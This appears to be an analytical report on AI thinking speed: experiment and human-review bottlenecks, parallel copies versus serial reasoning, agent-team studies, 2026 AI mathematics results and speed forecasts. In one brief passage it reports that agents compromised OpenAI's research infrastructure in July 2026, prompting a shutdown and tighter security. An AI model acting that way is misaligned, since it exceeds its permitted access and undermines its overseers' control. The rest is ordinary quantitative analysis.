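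Faster start-up won't shorten the longest waits much. If every tool call under a minute took no time, the developers in *TraceLab* would save only 15% of their tool time. Some of the long calls are presumably builds and test suites, which better software or more processors could shorten. Others have to wait for an experiment to finish.

### Experiments and training runs

In AI research, the experiment is often a training run, and its length depends on how much computing power the researcher can get. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered an extreme case in which a company replaces each employee with 30 equally skilled digital copies that think 30 times faster, for 900 times as much thinking in total. The company has enough computing power to run the copies without giving up any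 experiments. The researchers guessed that AI would progress perhaps two to twenty times faster.

Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computers. If we treat the copies as a single 900-fold speed-up, Amdahl's law implies that between 5% and 50% of today's research time is spent on waiting that more thought can't shorten. That range comes from guesses by five people. Forethought found them through its own contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

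More recent data are consistent with this. OpenAI reports that its researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. By then they were using coding agents much more, but they also had far more computing power, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The company expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, which is what Amdahl's law predicts.

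Companies can shorten waits for computation by buying more chips, but money shortens biological waits much less. Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide. A mouse pregnancy lasts around three weeks, or about 57 years for a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. If a trial has to follow patients for two years, a faster mind can't finish it sooner.

Chip-making is somewhere in between. According to Dally, eight people used to spend about ten months redrawing Nvidia's library of standard circuits for each new manufacturing process, and a program now does the job with better results. Manufacturing the chips still takes around three months. If a project consisted only of these two stages, making the redrawing instant would shorten it from 13 months to three, a speed-up of 4.3x.

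Mathematics is close to the other extreme. It needs no lab equipment, so nearly all the work is thinking. A mathematician can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step, often within minutes. The invented figures below illustrate how much the overall speed-up depends on the field.

| Work | Thinking, at human speed | Waiting | Overall speed-up, thinking 10x faster | Overall speed-up, thinking 1,000x faster |
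|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof with a machine check | 40 hours | 2 minutes | 9.9x | 546x |
| Program with a test suite | 110 minutes | 10 minutes | 5.7x | 12x |
| AI experiment with a training run | 40 hours | 40 hours | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| Cell-culture experiment | 40 hours | 500 hours | 1.07x | 1.08x |

At 1,000x, even the proof gets an overall speed-up of only 546x, because of a two-minute check. The program checks only that the proof follows from what the author wrote, so someone also has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. If a mathematician spends an hour on that, the overall speed-up falls to about 38x.

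### Waiting for people

Some waits, like that hour, remain even when the tools are fast. The effective-time formula already includes the time a person spends checking each attempt, but people also have to choose tasks, answer questions and grant permission, and they may be asleep when an agent needs them.

In early 2025, a METR experiment found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The 16 developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

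Amdahl's law has no term for this, because it assumes that speeding up one part of a job adds no new work. A more realistic version is

new time = (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* + extra work

The extra work includes writing instructions, waiting for the model and correcting its output. In METR's trial, tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it. If AI had cut the original work by, say, 20%, the extra work would have taken 39% of the original time. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it wrote.

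That result came from the tools of early 2025 and is no guide to today's agents. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and published its results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers had left out some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. An 18% time saving is a speed-up of only 1.2x, even though the models wrote code many times faster than people.

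By 2026, AI was writing most of the code at some companies, but people were still checking it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generated three quarters of Google's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that human developers then reviewed it. The share of code AI writes doesn't measure how much time it saves. If writing code takes up 40% of an engineer's week and AI does three quarters of it instantly, the engineer saves 30% of the week, a speed-up of 1.4x before counting any extra reviewing. Google also says that agents and developers working together finished one complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. Migrations are repetitive and easy to test, so this is probably close to the best case.

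Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research, though AI was automating some parts of it while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the code changes.

The resulting delay depends on how long each person takes to respond, which the 88% doesn't measure. If an agent spends ten minutes on each change and waits an hour whenever it needs a person, the average change takes 63 minutes. An infinitely fast agent would reduce that to 53 minutes, a speed-up of 1.2x. Halving the share of changes that need a person would instead reduce it to 36 minutes.

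In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed by AI's contribution. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both accounts could be right if AI helps with much of the work but hasn't yet sped up overall progress enough to measure, or if the situation changed in the weeks between them. His remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a report that set out to measure the effect.

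OpenAI's figures also suggest that agents often need human help with longer tasks. Over the six months before its September 2026 report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

People also slow the agent's own work. Zhu and colleagues found that users often took so long to read a reply and type the next request that the provider had already deleted the conversation's key-value cache, so the model had to read everything again. Because of these deletions, the models reprocessed 3.8 tokens of old text for every token of new text they read. Even so, developers often left the agents alone for long stretches. Half of the sessions contained no more than one request, and a typical session involved 25 tool calls.

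Some waits are deliberate. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security. For a mind running 1,000 times as fast as a human, two weeks is 38 years of thought. A company could avoid such delays by skipping the safeguards, but it would lose their protection.

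### Can a fast mind make better use of the wait?

A fast mind could plan its work to wait less, whereas Amdahl's law treats the amount of waiting as fixed. For example, a team might normally run ten one-week experiments in sequence when a month of extra thought could show that three were enough. A mind running at 1,000x would do that thinking in 43 minutes and save seven weeks.

Some evidence suggests that agents need fewer rounds of tool use when they think more. Yuan and colleagues ran two models with and without written-out reasoning. On a set of data-analysis tasks, Google's Gemma 4 averaged 18 rounds with reasoning and 109 without it. Much of that difference arose because the model without reasoning kept trying to edit files in a way that almost never worked. Reasoning usually reduced the rounds for the other model, Qwen3.6, too, but by less.

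Forethought's researchers disagreed about how far this could go in AI research. They thought faster thinkers could catch subtle mistakes before running an experiment, monitor it constantly and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. One argued that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing better ones could matter enormously. Another replied, in effect, that people already choose well and that noisy results limit how good anyone can get. Running many small experiments instead of a few large ones would help only where the small-scale results also hold at large scale. Forethought's example is training from human feedback, which may not improve very small models even though it works well on large ones.

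Current agents are not yet good enough at research to settle the question. Epoch AI asked several of them to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time on experiments. This is evidence that today's agents don't plan experiments unusually well, but it is little evidence about an em of a leading scientist, who would have far more time to think between experiments than the original scientist.

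Simulation is another way to avoid a physical wait, and engineers already simulate chips before making them. But gaps in knowledge limit a simulation's accuracy, and biologists often most need experiments whose outcomes nobody can yet calculate. A Forethought researcher named protein folding and fusion reactor control as areas where AI needs real-world data to confirm its progress, and suggested using abundant AI thinking to design laboratories that give faster physical feedback.

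A fast mind can also work on something else while it waits. If each project needs ten hours of human thought and 90 hours of laboratory time, a person could keep ten going at once. A mind running 1,000 times faster would need only 36 seconds of thought for each, so it could keep about 9,000 going if it had 9,000 sets of equipment. It would finish about 1,000 times as many projects in the same period, but each would still take about 90 hours, compared with 100 for the person.

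OpenAI's researchers similarly shifted computing power to other models when new security rules restricted experiments on its Astra models in August 2026. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power while the Astra experiments waited.

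## Can many parallel copies replace one fast mind?

A company that wants more thinking from its chips can make its model faster or run more copies of it. Running more copies is far cheaper and works just as well when a job splits into independent parts, but it can't speed up a line of reasoning in which each step depends on the result of the last. Most jobs combine both kinds of work, so low serial speed matters much more for some than for others.

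### Why companies run so many copies

Copies are cheap because a chip can read the model's weights once for everyone it is serving. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the arithmetic for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. In the simplest version of the calculation, the time to serve *B* users at once is the larger of

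869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds (moving data) and 1.5*B* milliseconds (arithmetic)

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 667,000 |

Going from one user to 869 slows each user by a third but multiplies the total token output by 580. Running a single mind on the whole rack therefore gives it 1.5 times the speed at 580 times the price per token. Above 869 users, the arithmetic units are full, so adding users slows everyone down without raising the total.

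Real racks are slower for a single user than idealized ones. When Epoch AI fitted its model to measured runs, it found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, which would keep any one user below 200 tokens per second without speculative decoding. The rack's total output fell only to about 400,000 tokens per second.

Hanson didn't expect this for ems, because he thought their cost would rise only in proportion to their speed. One reason for the difference is that each em would have its own set of connections, shaped by what it had learned, so a computer couldn't read one set and use it for thousands of ems. An owner of ems would lose nothing by choosing speed over more copies, and would gain whenever the work couldn't be split up. The owner of a language model has to pay a large premium for speed, so choosing it makes sense only when the work is worth the extra money.

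### How much thinking the world's chips could do

Epoch AI also estimated how much text the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. Those chips make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The last column divides the result by 8.4 tokens per second, the assumed speed at which people think in words.

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Output tokens per second | Equivalent number of people thinking non-stop |
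|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2.4 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 710 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 60 million |

Agents usually work with long inputs, so the lower rows fit them better. Epoch AI expects the totals to grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. The best models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, so the same chips would produce less text when running them.

The estimate requires that each user get at least 35 tokens per second, about four times the speed of human thought. At that speed, the chips could run between 14 million and 570 million streams, but nobody could combine these streams into one mind running a billion times faster than a person.

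The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made a forecast of this kind in *What will GPT 2030 look like*, the source of the "sped-up worker". He predicted that a developer in 2030 could get 1.8 million years of human work out of its model in 2.4 months. At five times human speed, that takes 1.8 million copies. It would take about 39 million employees working 2,000 hours a year to do as much in the same time. But 2.4 months at five times human speed is one year, so no single line of thought could advance by more than a year. If a problem needed one person to think for 20 years, each step building on the last, 1.8 million copies would be no nearer to solving it than one copy.

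### What a fast mind can do that copies can't

A mind that runs 100 times faster can always do the work of 100 copies by spending a hundredth of each second on each of their jobs, so that every job advances at normal speed. Its only disadvantage is that it needs enough memory to hold 100 unfinished jobs. *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. To the objection that groups combine different knowledge and approaches, it answers that one fast mind could try different approaches at different times. The objection is also weaker for copies of a single model, because they start with the same knowledge.

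One fast mind can do the work of many parallel copies. If checking 1,000 contracts for a particular clause takes ten minutes each, one person would need about a week without sleep. A thousand copies working in parallel would finish in ten minutes, and so would one mind running 1,000 times as fast.

Suppose the job is to fill in a grid 1,000 squares wide and 1,000 deep. A fixed rule determines whether each square is black or white, based on the three nearest squares in the row above. At one square per second, a person would need nearly 12 days. A thousand copies could fill a whole row each second and finish in 17 minutes, the same as a mind at 1,000x. But a million copies would also take 17 minutes, because nobody can fill in a square until the three above it are done. A mind running a million times faster would finish in one second.

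The grid is a real example from computer science. Under Rule 110, such a grid can carry out any computation. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show how eight simple instructions can rule out shortcuts. The hypothesis is that for many important problems, including reasoning and decision-making, more parallel computing isn't enough and progress needs more steps in sequence.

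They define a serial problem with circuits made of simple logic gates. The circuit's width is the number of gates working at the same time, and its depth is the number of layers a signal passes through, so width corresponds to copies and depth to time. A problem of size *N* counts as parallel if a circuit can solve it with

- a width that grows no faster than some fixed power of *N*, and
- a depth that grows no faster than some fixed power of log *N*.

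Adding up numbers is parallel in this sense. For 1,024 numbers, 512 helpers each add one pair, then 256 helpers add pairs of the results, and so on, so the total takes ten rounds instead of 1,023 additions in a row. A problem that no such circuit can solve is inherently serial. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial, but nobody had proved this, so Liu and colleagues had to assume it.

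The definition explains why language models benefit from writing out their reasoning. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, however long the problem is. Under the same assumption, no network of fixed depth can solve every case of an inherently serial problem in one pass. The model runs another pass for each token it writes, so a longer chain of reasoning adds depth. Liu and colleagues also prove that refining an answer by diffusion doesn't add depth, even with unlimited rounds. Their proof assumes that the answer's complexity stays fixed as the problem grows. A diffusion model that writes one block after another still gets some depth from the sequence of blocks.

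The theory has important limits. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and most cases in practice may be easier to divide. An approximate answer may also be good enough and quicker to find in parallel. And some problems are hard because they have an enormous number of possibilities, not because they take many steps in sequence. In a search for a proof of a given length, for example, copies can share out the candidates, and a computer can check each one quickly.

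### Longer reasoning or more attempts?

Researchers can test whether ten copies of a language model are as good as one copy running ten times faster by giving both the same total number of tokens. If the model can write 10,000 tokens in the time available, ten copies produce ten separate attempts of that length, while the faster model could write one chain of 100,000 tokens.

On reasoning tests, one long chain of reasoning usually does better than many parallel ones. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five open models on three difficult benchmarks. Chains that built on earlier attempts beat a majority vote among independent chains in 95.6% of the configurations. Liu and colleagues cite similar results on four sets of competition mathematics problems. They also cite a test on graduate-level science questions, where voting stopped helping after a while but longer reasoning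 kept raising the score until the model ran out of context.

Many parallel copies can fall far short of one fast mind on problems with many dependent steps. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) found problems of this kind, in which a model has to work out which points in a graph are connected, where one long chain of reasoning is worth exponentially many short ones. Suppose, for example, that a maze has 20 forks, each with two passages, one of which is a dead end. Someone who can turn back needs to try at most 40 passages. A copy that has time for only 20 has to guess right at every fork, and has about a one in a million chance of doing so.

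Long, repetitive jobs also favour a single chain of reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on tasks that required it to carry out steps correctly over many turns. Letting it write out its reasoning helped a lot, but spending the same number of tokens on a majority vote at each turn barely helped.

Other studies favour more attempts. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave models 16,000 tokens per question and found that parallel attempts scored about 22% higher than a single attempt extended past the point where the model would have stopped, and 47% higher than one held to an exact length. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that many short answers without long reasoning could together beat one full reasoning chain and finish much sooner. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved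 LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that voting only among the attempts that finished first worked better.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A model that has run out of useful ideas gains nothing from writing more, and may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. But a faster model could stop there and use the remaining time for another attempt, so it can always imitate parallel copies by making their attempts one after another. The 2025 results favouring parallel attempts therefore mean that copies are sometimes as good as speed, but they don't give an example of copies doing something a faster model couldn't.

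The performance of parallel copies also depends on the method for choosing among their answers. On a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of 101 independent attempts is right about 98% of the time if each attempt is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. If a reliable check can identify a correct answer, only one attempt needs to succeed. With a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is about 99%.

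Both calculations assume the attempts are independent, but copies of one model often fail on the same tasks, as METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 showed.

### Teams of agents

Copies can also talk to each other, divide up the work and check each other's results. This should in principle work better than separate attempts, which can't share what they discover, but the conversation uses tokens and can spread mistakes.

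*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, all with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent (a relative gain, like going from 30 to 54 points). On web browsing, agents that talked directly to each other scored 9.2% higher. On a planning game in which every move depends on the earlier ones, all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

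Kim and colleagues give two main reasons for the losses. Sharing a fixed budget leaves each agent with fewer tokens, which hurts most when the task involves many tools. Mistakes also spread, growing 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent alone succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The statistical model behind these patterns explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide.

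Studies that favour teams often compare several agents with a single quick answer, which ignores the extra tokens the team uses. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies. The team beat one quick answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when a single agent was allowed repeated attempts. On average, teams scored about four percentage points lower than repeated or budget-matched attempts by one agent.

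In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time across 14 pairs of model and benchmark. When five agents debated the question, they were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote on the answers they gave before debating would have been right 74.7% of the time and used less computation.

*PACE* includes a simple model of how this can happen. Suppose that in each round of debate, 30% of the agents with a wrong answer are corrected, while 10% of those with a right answer are talked out of it. Accuracy then moves towards

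30% ÷ (30% + 10%) = 75%

When agents use each other's input, a team that starts at 60% improves but one that starts at 90% gets worse, so the best agents risk the largest drop in performance.

Talking also gets expensive as a team grows, because everyone has to read what everyone else wrote. For *K* agents debating over *T* rounds, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate costs as much as

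*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

separate answers, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer. If the question and the answer are equally long, two rounds between five agents cost as much as 20 separate answers. Two rounds between 50 agents cost as much as 1,325. A coordinator avoids most of this but can read only so much. If it has room for a million tokens, it can take in 100 reports of 10,000 tokens each, and then it needs managers under it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats this limit as one of the main reasons why adding agents eventually stops helping.

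Teams can still do well when one agent has too much to read. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that one agent did at least as well as a team with the same number of reasoning tokens, but predicts that this may not hold when a long or messy context confuses the single agent. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team of 8-billion-parameter agents answered in 7.9 seconds on average, while a single agent of the same size took 21.8 seconds. The team was faster even though its members mostly worked one after another. Each member read only a short prompt, while the single agent reread the whole conversation at every turn.

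Most of these experiments compare how many right answers each method gets from a fixed number of tokens. A team that wastes half its tokens may still be useful if it finishes in a tenth of the time, and tokens from extra copies are cheap. Human organisations accept similar waste. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important discoveries to estimate that discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about the same factor. The commenter blamed poor organisation, and others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The lists may also include only a limited number of discoveries per decade, however many were made, which would exaggerate the decline.

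### The mathematics of late 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for the effects of breadth and depth, because so little of the work is waiting.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

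This is pure breadth, because the 4,000 problems were mostly independent and the copies didn't need to communicate. At three hours each, one copy would have taken about seven weeks to work through the 372 successes alone, while enough copies could have done them all in an afternoon. But only about 234 of the 4,000 problems, or 6%, were fully solved. Someone who wants many new theorems can make up for that rate by trying more problems, but it would usually have failed someone who needed one particular theorem.

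Three hours of computing may include several streams of thought running at once. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate 1 to 20 million tokens per result. At 60 tokens per second, a single stream writes only about 650,000 tokens in three hours, so a typical result may have involved 2 to 30 streams at once. Leech and colleagues think the computing estimate rules out the huge teams that OpenAI had used a month earlier.

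Although the release covered many separate problems, some of the work had to be done in sequence. The best-known result, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that it needed far more than three hours. Four other papers in the release cite it. The proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two more of the new results, so the model could not have completed it without them.

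In September, OpenAI had used many more copies on a single problem, Navier–Stokes, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the number at 10,000. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents reached their answer about 88 hours after the first one started, and that writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

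If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they ran for a combined total of about 100 years. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had worked on the same problem for almost a year before a breakthrough in August. OpenAI's agents took about a hundredth of that calendar time, but there were 5,000 times as many agents as mathematicians. The comparison is rough because the mathematicians had help from AI models, and OpenAI started its run after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which is a valuable hint that a solution exists.

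The best candidate for a deep result from parallel copies is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s, implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster at answering yes-or-no questions about random data. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running several instances of an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of its run. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems.

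The table shows how long a single line of thought could have been in each case if the models think in words ten times as fast as a person. The last column converts this into 40-hour weeks.

| Result | Run time | Agents | Longest possible line of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average result in OpenAI's October release | about 3 hours of computing | usually one | less than 1 working week |
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours | 10,000 | 22 working weeks |
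| Aaronson–Ambainis | up to 72 hours | several | 18 working weeks |

Both famous problems took runs of several days, long enough to do the equivalent of months of one person's work. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, was surprised not to find the conjecture in the October release and assumed OpenAI had tried it. If so, a three-hour attempt failed on a problem that a three-day run solved. That fits the idea that hard problems need long chains of thought, but the two companies also used different models. Aaronson doesn't know how much Physical Superintelligence's own software contributed, and a three-day run might consist mostly of short, failed attempts.

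Dividing the conjecture's 17 or so years by three days gives an unreliable estimate of the speed-up, about 2,000x. According to Aaronson, some specialists built their whole research programmes around the conjecture, but they had proved only special cases, so 17 years isn't how long people need for the full proof. The AI proof also uses earlier ideas from several mathematicians, so part of the work was done before the run began.

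A proof's length is no better a guide to its depth. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities around Lean and its mathematical library have verified the proof, and *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives its length as more than 250,000 pages. At 500 words per page, a single stream writing 60 tokens per second would need about a month just to write it out. Many copies could write it much faster if most pages prove separate lemmas, but not if each page depends on the one before.

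## How have forecasts of language-model speed held up?

Most forecasters of language-model speed expected models to think between 5 and 100 times faster than people, far less than the thousandfold speed-up that Hanson thought typical for ems. None of the dated forecasts of thinking speed had reached its target date by December 2026, so any assessment is provisional. The most modest forecast already looks right, since leading models write a little more than five times as fast as people think in words. The forecasts for 2027 will be right only if models become much faster within months.

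### Five times human speed by 2030

In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt published a median forecast that language models in 2030 would process five times as many words per minute as a person, whose thinking speed he put at 380 words per minute. His range from the 25th to the 75th percentile was 0.5x to 20x, so he thought the true figure was as likely to fall outside that range as inside it.

He started from measurements made in April 2023. GPT-4 wrote 370 words per minute, almost exactly the human rate, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 1,200. In the test, each model counted upwards, and a regression removed the delay before the first word. By the week he published, GPT-4 had sped up to about 540 words per minute.

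Steinhardt spent more than ten hours studying trends in model size and hardware and remained mostly uncertain, because larger models run slower while better chips and software speed them up. He settled on 5x partly because he thought users would gain little from anything faster.

In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra wrote about 2,100 words per minute and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2,800, or 5.6 and 7.4 times the human rate. Both speeds exceeded the median forecast more than three years early. The margin is small, though, and depends on how many tokens make up a word. Steinhardt used 1.33 tokens per word but suspected that 1.5 or even 2 was more realistic. At 2 tokens per word, the models' speeds fall to 3.7 and 4.9 times the human rate.

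It's hard to say whether speeds will keep rising. OpenAI's flagship became nearly six times faster between April 2023 and November 2026, and another gain of that size by mid-2030 would take it to about 32x, above Steinhardt's range. But the 2023 flagship, GPT-4, was slow even for its time, and Anthropic's models show no such trend. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) lists the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best models of 2024, at 66 and 58 tokens per second. Fable 5.1 is far more capable but no faster, at 55 to 69. Anthropic has apparently used better hardware to run more capable models or serve more users rather than to increase speed. If other developers do the same until 2030, Steinhardt's median forecast will be close to correct.

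### Paying for 125x

Steinhardt also thought a developer could raise the speed from 5x to 125x, or about 1,050 tokens per second, by accepting a fivefold drop in throughput, which would make each token five times as expensive. The 25-fold gain in speed comes from the *k*² rule in his group's 2022 calculation, with *k* = 5.

The nearest product from a leading developer is Fable 5.2's fast mode, which probably reaches about 155 tokens per second, or 18x, at twice the normal price. Under the rule, doubling the cost should quadruple the speed, but Anthropic offers a speedup of at most 2.5 times. Prices are only a rough guide to cost, but the rule also stops holding once fixed delays between chips dominate. Davies and colleagues' upper limits for leading models, 1,000 to 2,500 tokens per second, suggest that 125x is just about possible. The less capable Mercury 2 already runs at that speed.

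Steinhardt's example of what 125x human speed would achieve contains a mistake. He wrote that a company with 1.8 million copies running at 5x could instead run a fifth as many at 125x and do 360,000 years of work in three days. But his own rule replaces 125 copies with one that is 25 times faster, so 1.8 million copies become 14,400. Those copies would do 14,400 years of work in three days, and would need 2.4 months to do 360,000 years of work.

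### Several days without correction

Steinhardt guessed that a 2030 model could work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it, an estimate he called "very rough". At 5x human speed, a person would have to step in every several hours. The models of 2023 got stuck after a few thousand tokens, and 3,000 tokens is about six minutes of human thought.

Agents have made much of that progress. The best public models of early 2026 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, or a day and a half of work. But people intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed, so agents still seem to need guidance within a day of ordinary software work.

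Language models can work for much longer on mathematics. The run that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture lasted up to three days, though it may have consisted of many shorter attempts. Steinhardt expected mathematics to benefit early because a program can check the work. He gave a 50% chance that a 2030 model would prove more of five randomly chosen theorems from a combinatorics journal than the median mathematician at the University of California, San Diego, and in less time. Those odds look far too low now that OpenAI has released hundreds of results on open problems, each of which took about three hours of computing.

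A reader replied to Steinhardt that a model able to work reliably for a day on many different kinds of task would very quickly progress to weeks, months and years. Nobody can test this yet, because agents can't work that reliably across so many kinds of task, as their failures in Epoch AI's November study show.

### Hundreds of thousands of fast copies in 2027

In 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario that follows a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, as AI takes over its research. The speed figures come from one of the scenario's background papers, *Compute Forecast*, by Romeo Dean (2025). Dean assumes that OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers.

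The fourth column below uses the scenario's figure for human thinking speed, 10 words per second, or 13.3 tokens per second at 1.33 tokens per word. This is 1.6 times Steinhardt's figure.

| Period | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Speed-up over human thinking | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | 300,000 | 230 | 17x | 69 million |
| April to June 2027 | 400,000 | 290 | 22x | 116 million |
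| July to September 2027 | 500,000 | 360 | 27x | 180 million |
| October to December 2027 | 600,000 | 430 | 32x | 258 million |

Dean's summary instead forecasts "about 1M copies of superintelligent AIs at 50x human thinking speed" for the end of 2027, or 500 words per second. That is 667 tokens per second for each copy and 667 million in total, 2.6 times the total in the table's last row, from the same share of computing power. Units may explain part of the gap. The table's 430 tokens per second becomes 43x human speed if each token counts as a word, or 51x at Steinhardt's slower human rate, but neither change explains the extra 400,000 copies.

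The scenario itself fits the table better. In it, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies at 30x in March 2027 and 300,000 at 50x in September. The company chose fewer, faster copies than the table lists for similar hardware, but their total output, 80 million and then 200 million tokens per second, is within about 16% of Dean's.

Dean's speeds follow from the memory limit on decoding:

1. The model has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. The stored context of each copy adds about 25 gigabytes.
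2. The company's chip reads 720 terabytes per second, as much as 200 H100s.
3. If one chip serves 440 copies, it has to read 16 terabytes for each step, so every copy gets 45 tokens per second.
4. If four chips share the model and serve 300 copies, they read 12.5 terabytes per step at four times the speed. That gives 230 tokens per second, the figure in the table.

The slow option, 45 tokens per second, is about the speed OpenAI's customers got from GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. Reaching 230 tokens per second depends on a chip that Dean expects AI to help the leading company design during 2027.

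Dean also says that the estimates don't fully account for delays between chips. The imagined model has 250 layers. With two exchanges per layer, each taking the 2.5 microseconds that Wang and colleagues measured on H100s, these delays would add 1.25 milliseconds per token. That fits within the 4.3 milliseconds available per token at 230 tokens per second, but exceeds the 0.74 milliseconds available at 1,350 tokens per second, Dean's fastest example.

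To reach 230 tokens per second by March 2027, Fable 5.1 would have to become 3.7 times faster, and Fable 5.2's fast mode about 50% faster. These comparisons are loose because the forecast concerns agents inside the leading company, which could give its own researchers faster service than it sells. The forecast for the number of copies is even harder to check. OpenAI put 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a thirtieth of the 300,000 forecast for early 2027, but that was one project, and the company was presumably running many other agents.

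### Thinking 30 times faster or finishing 30 times sooner?

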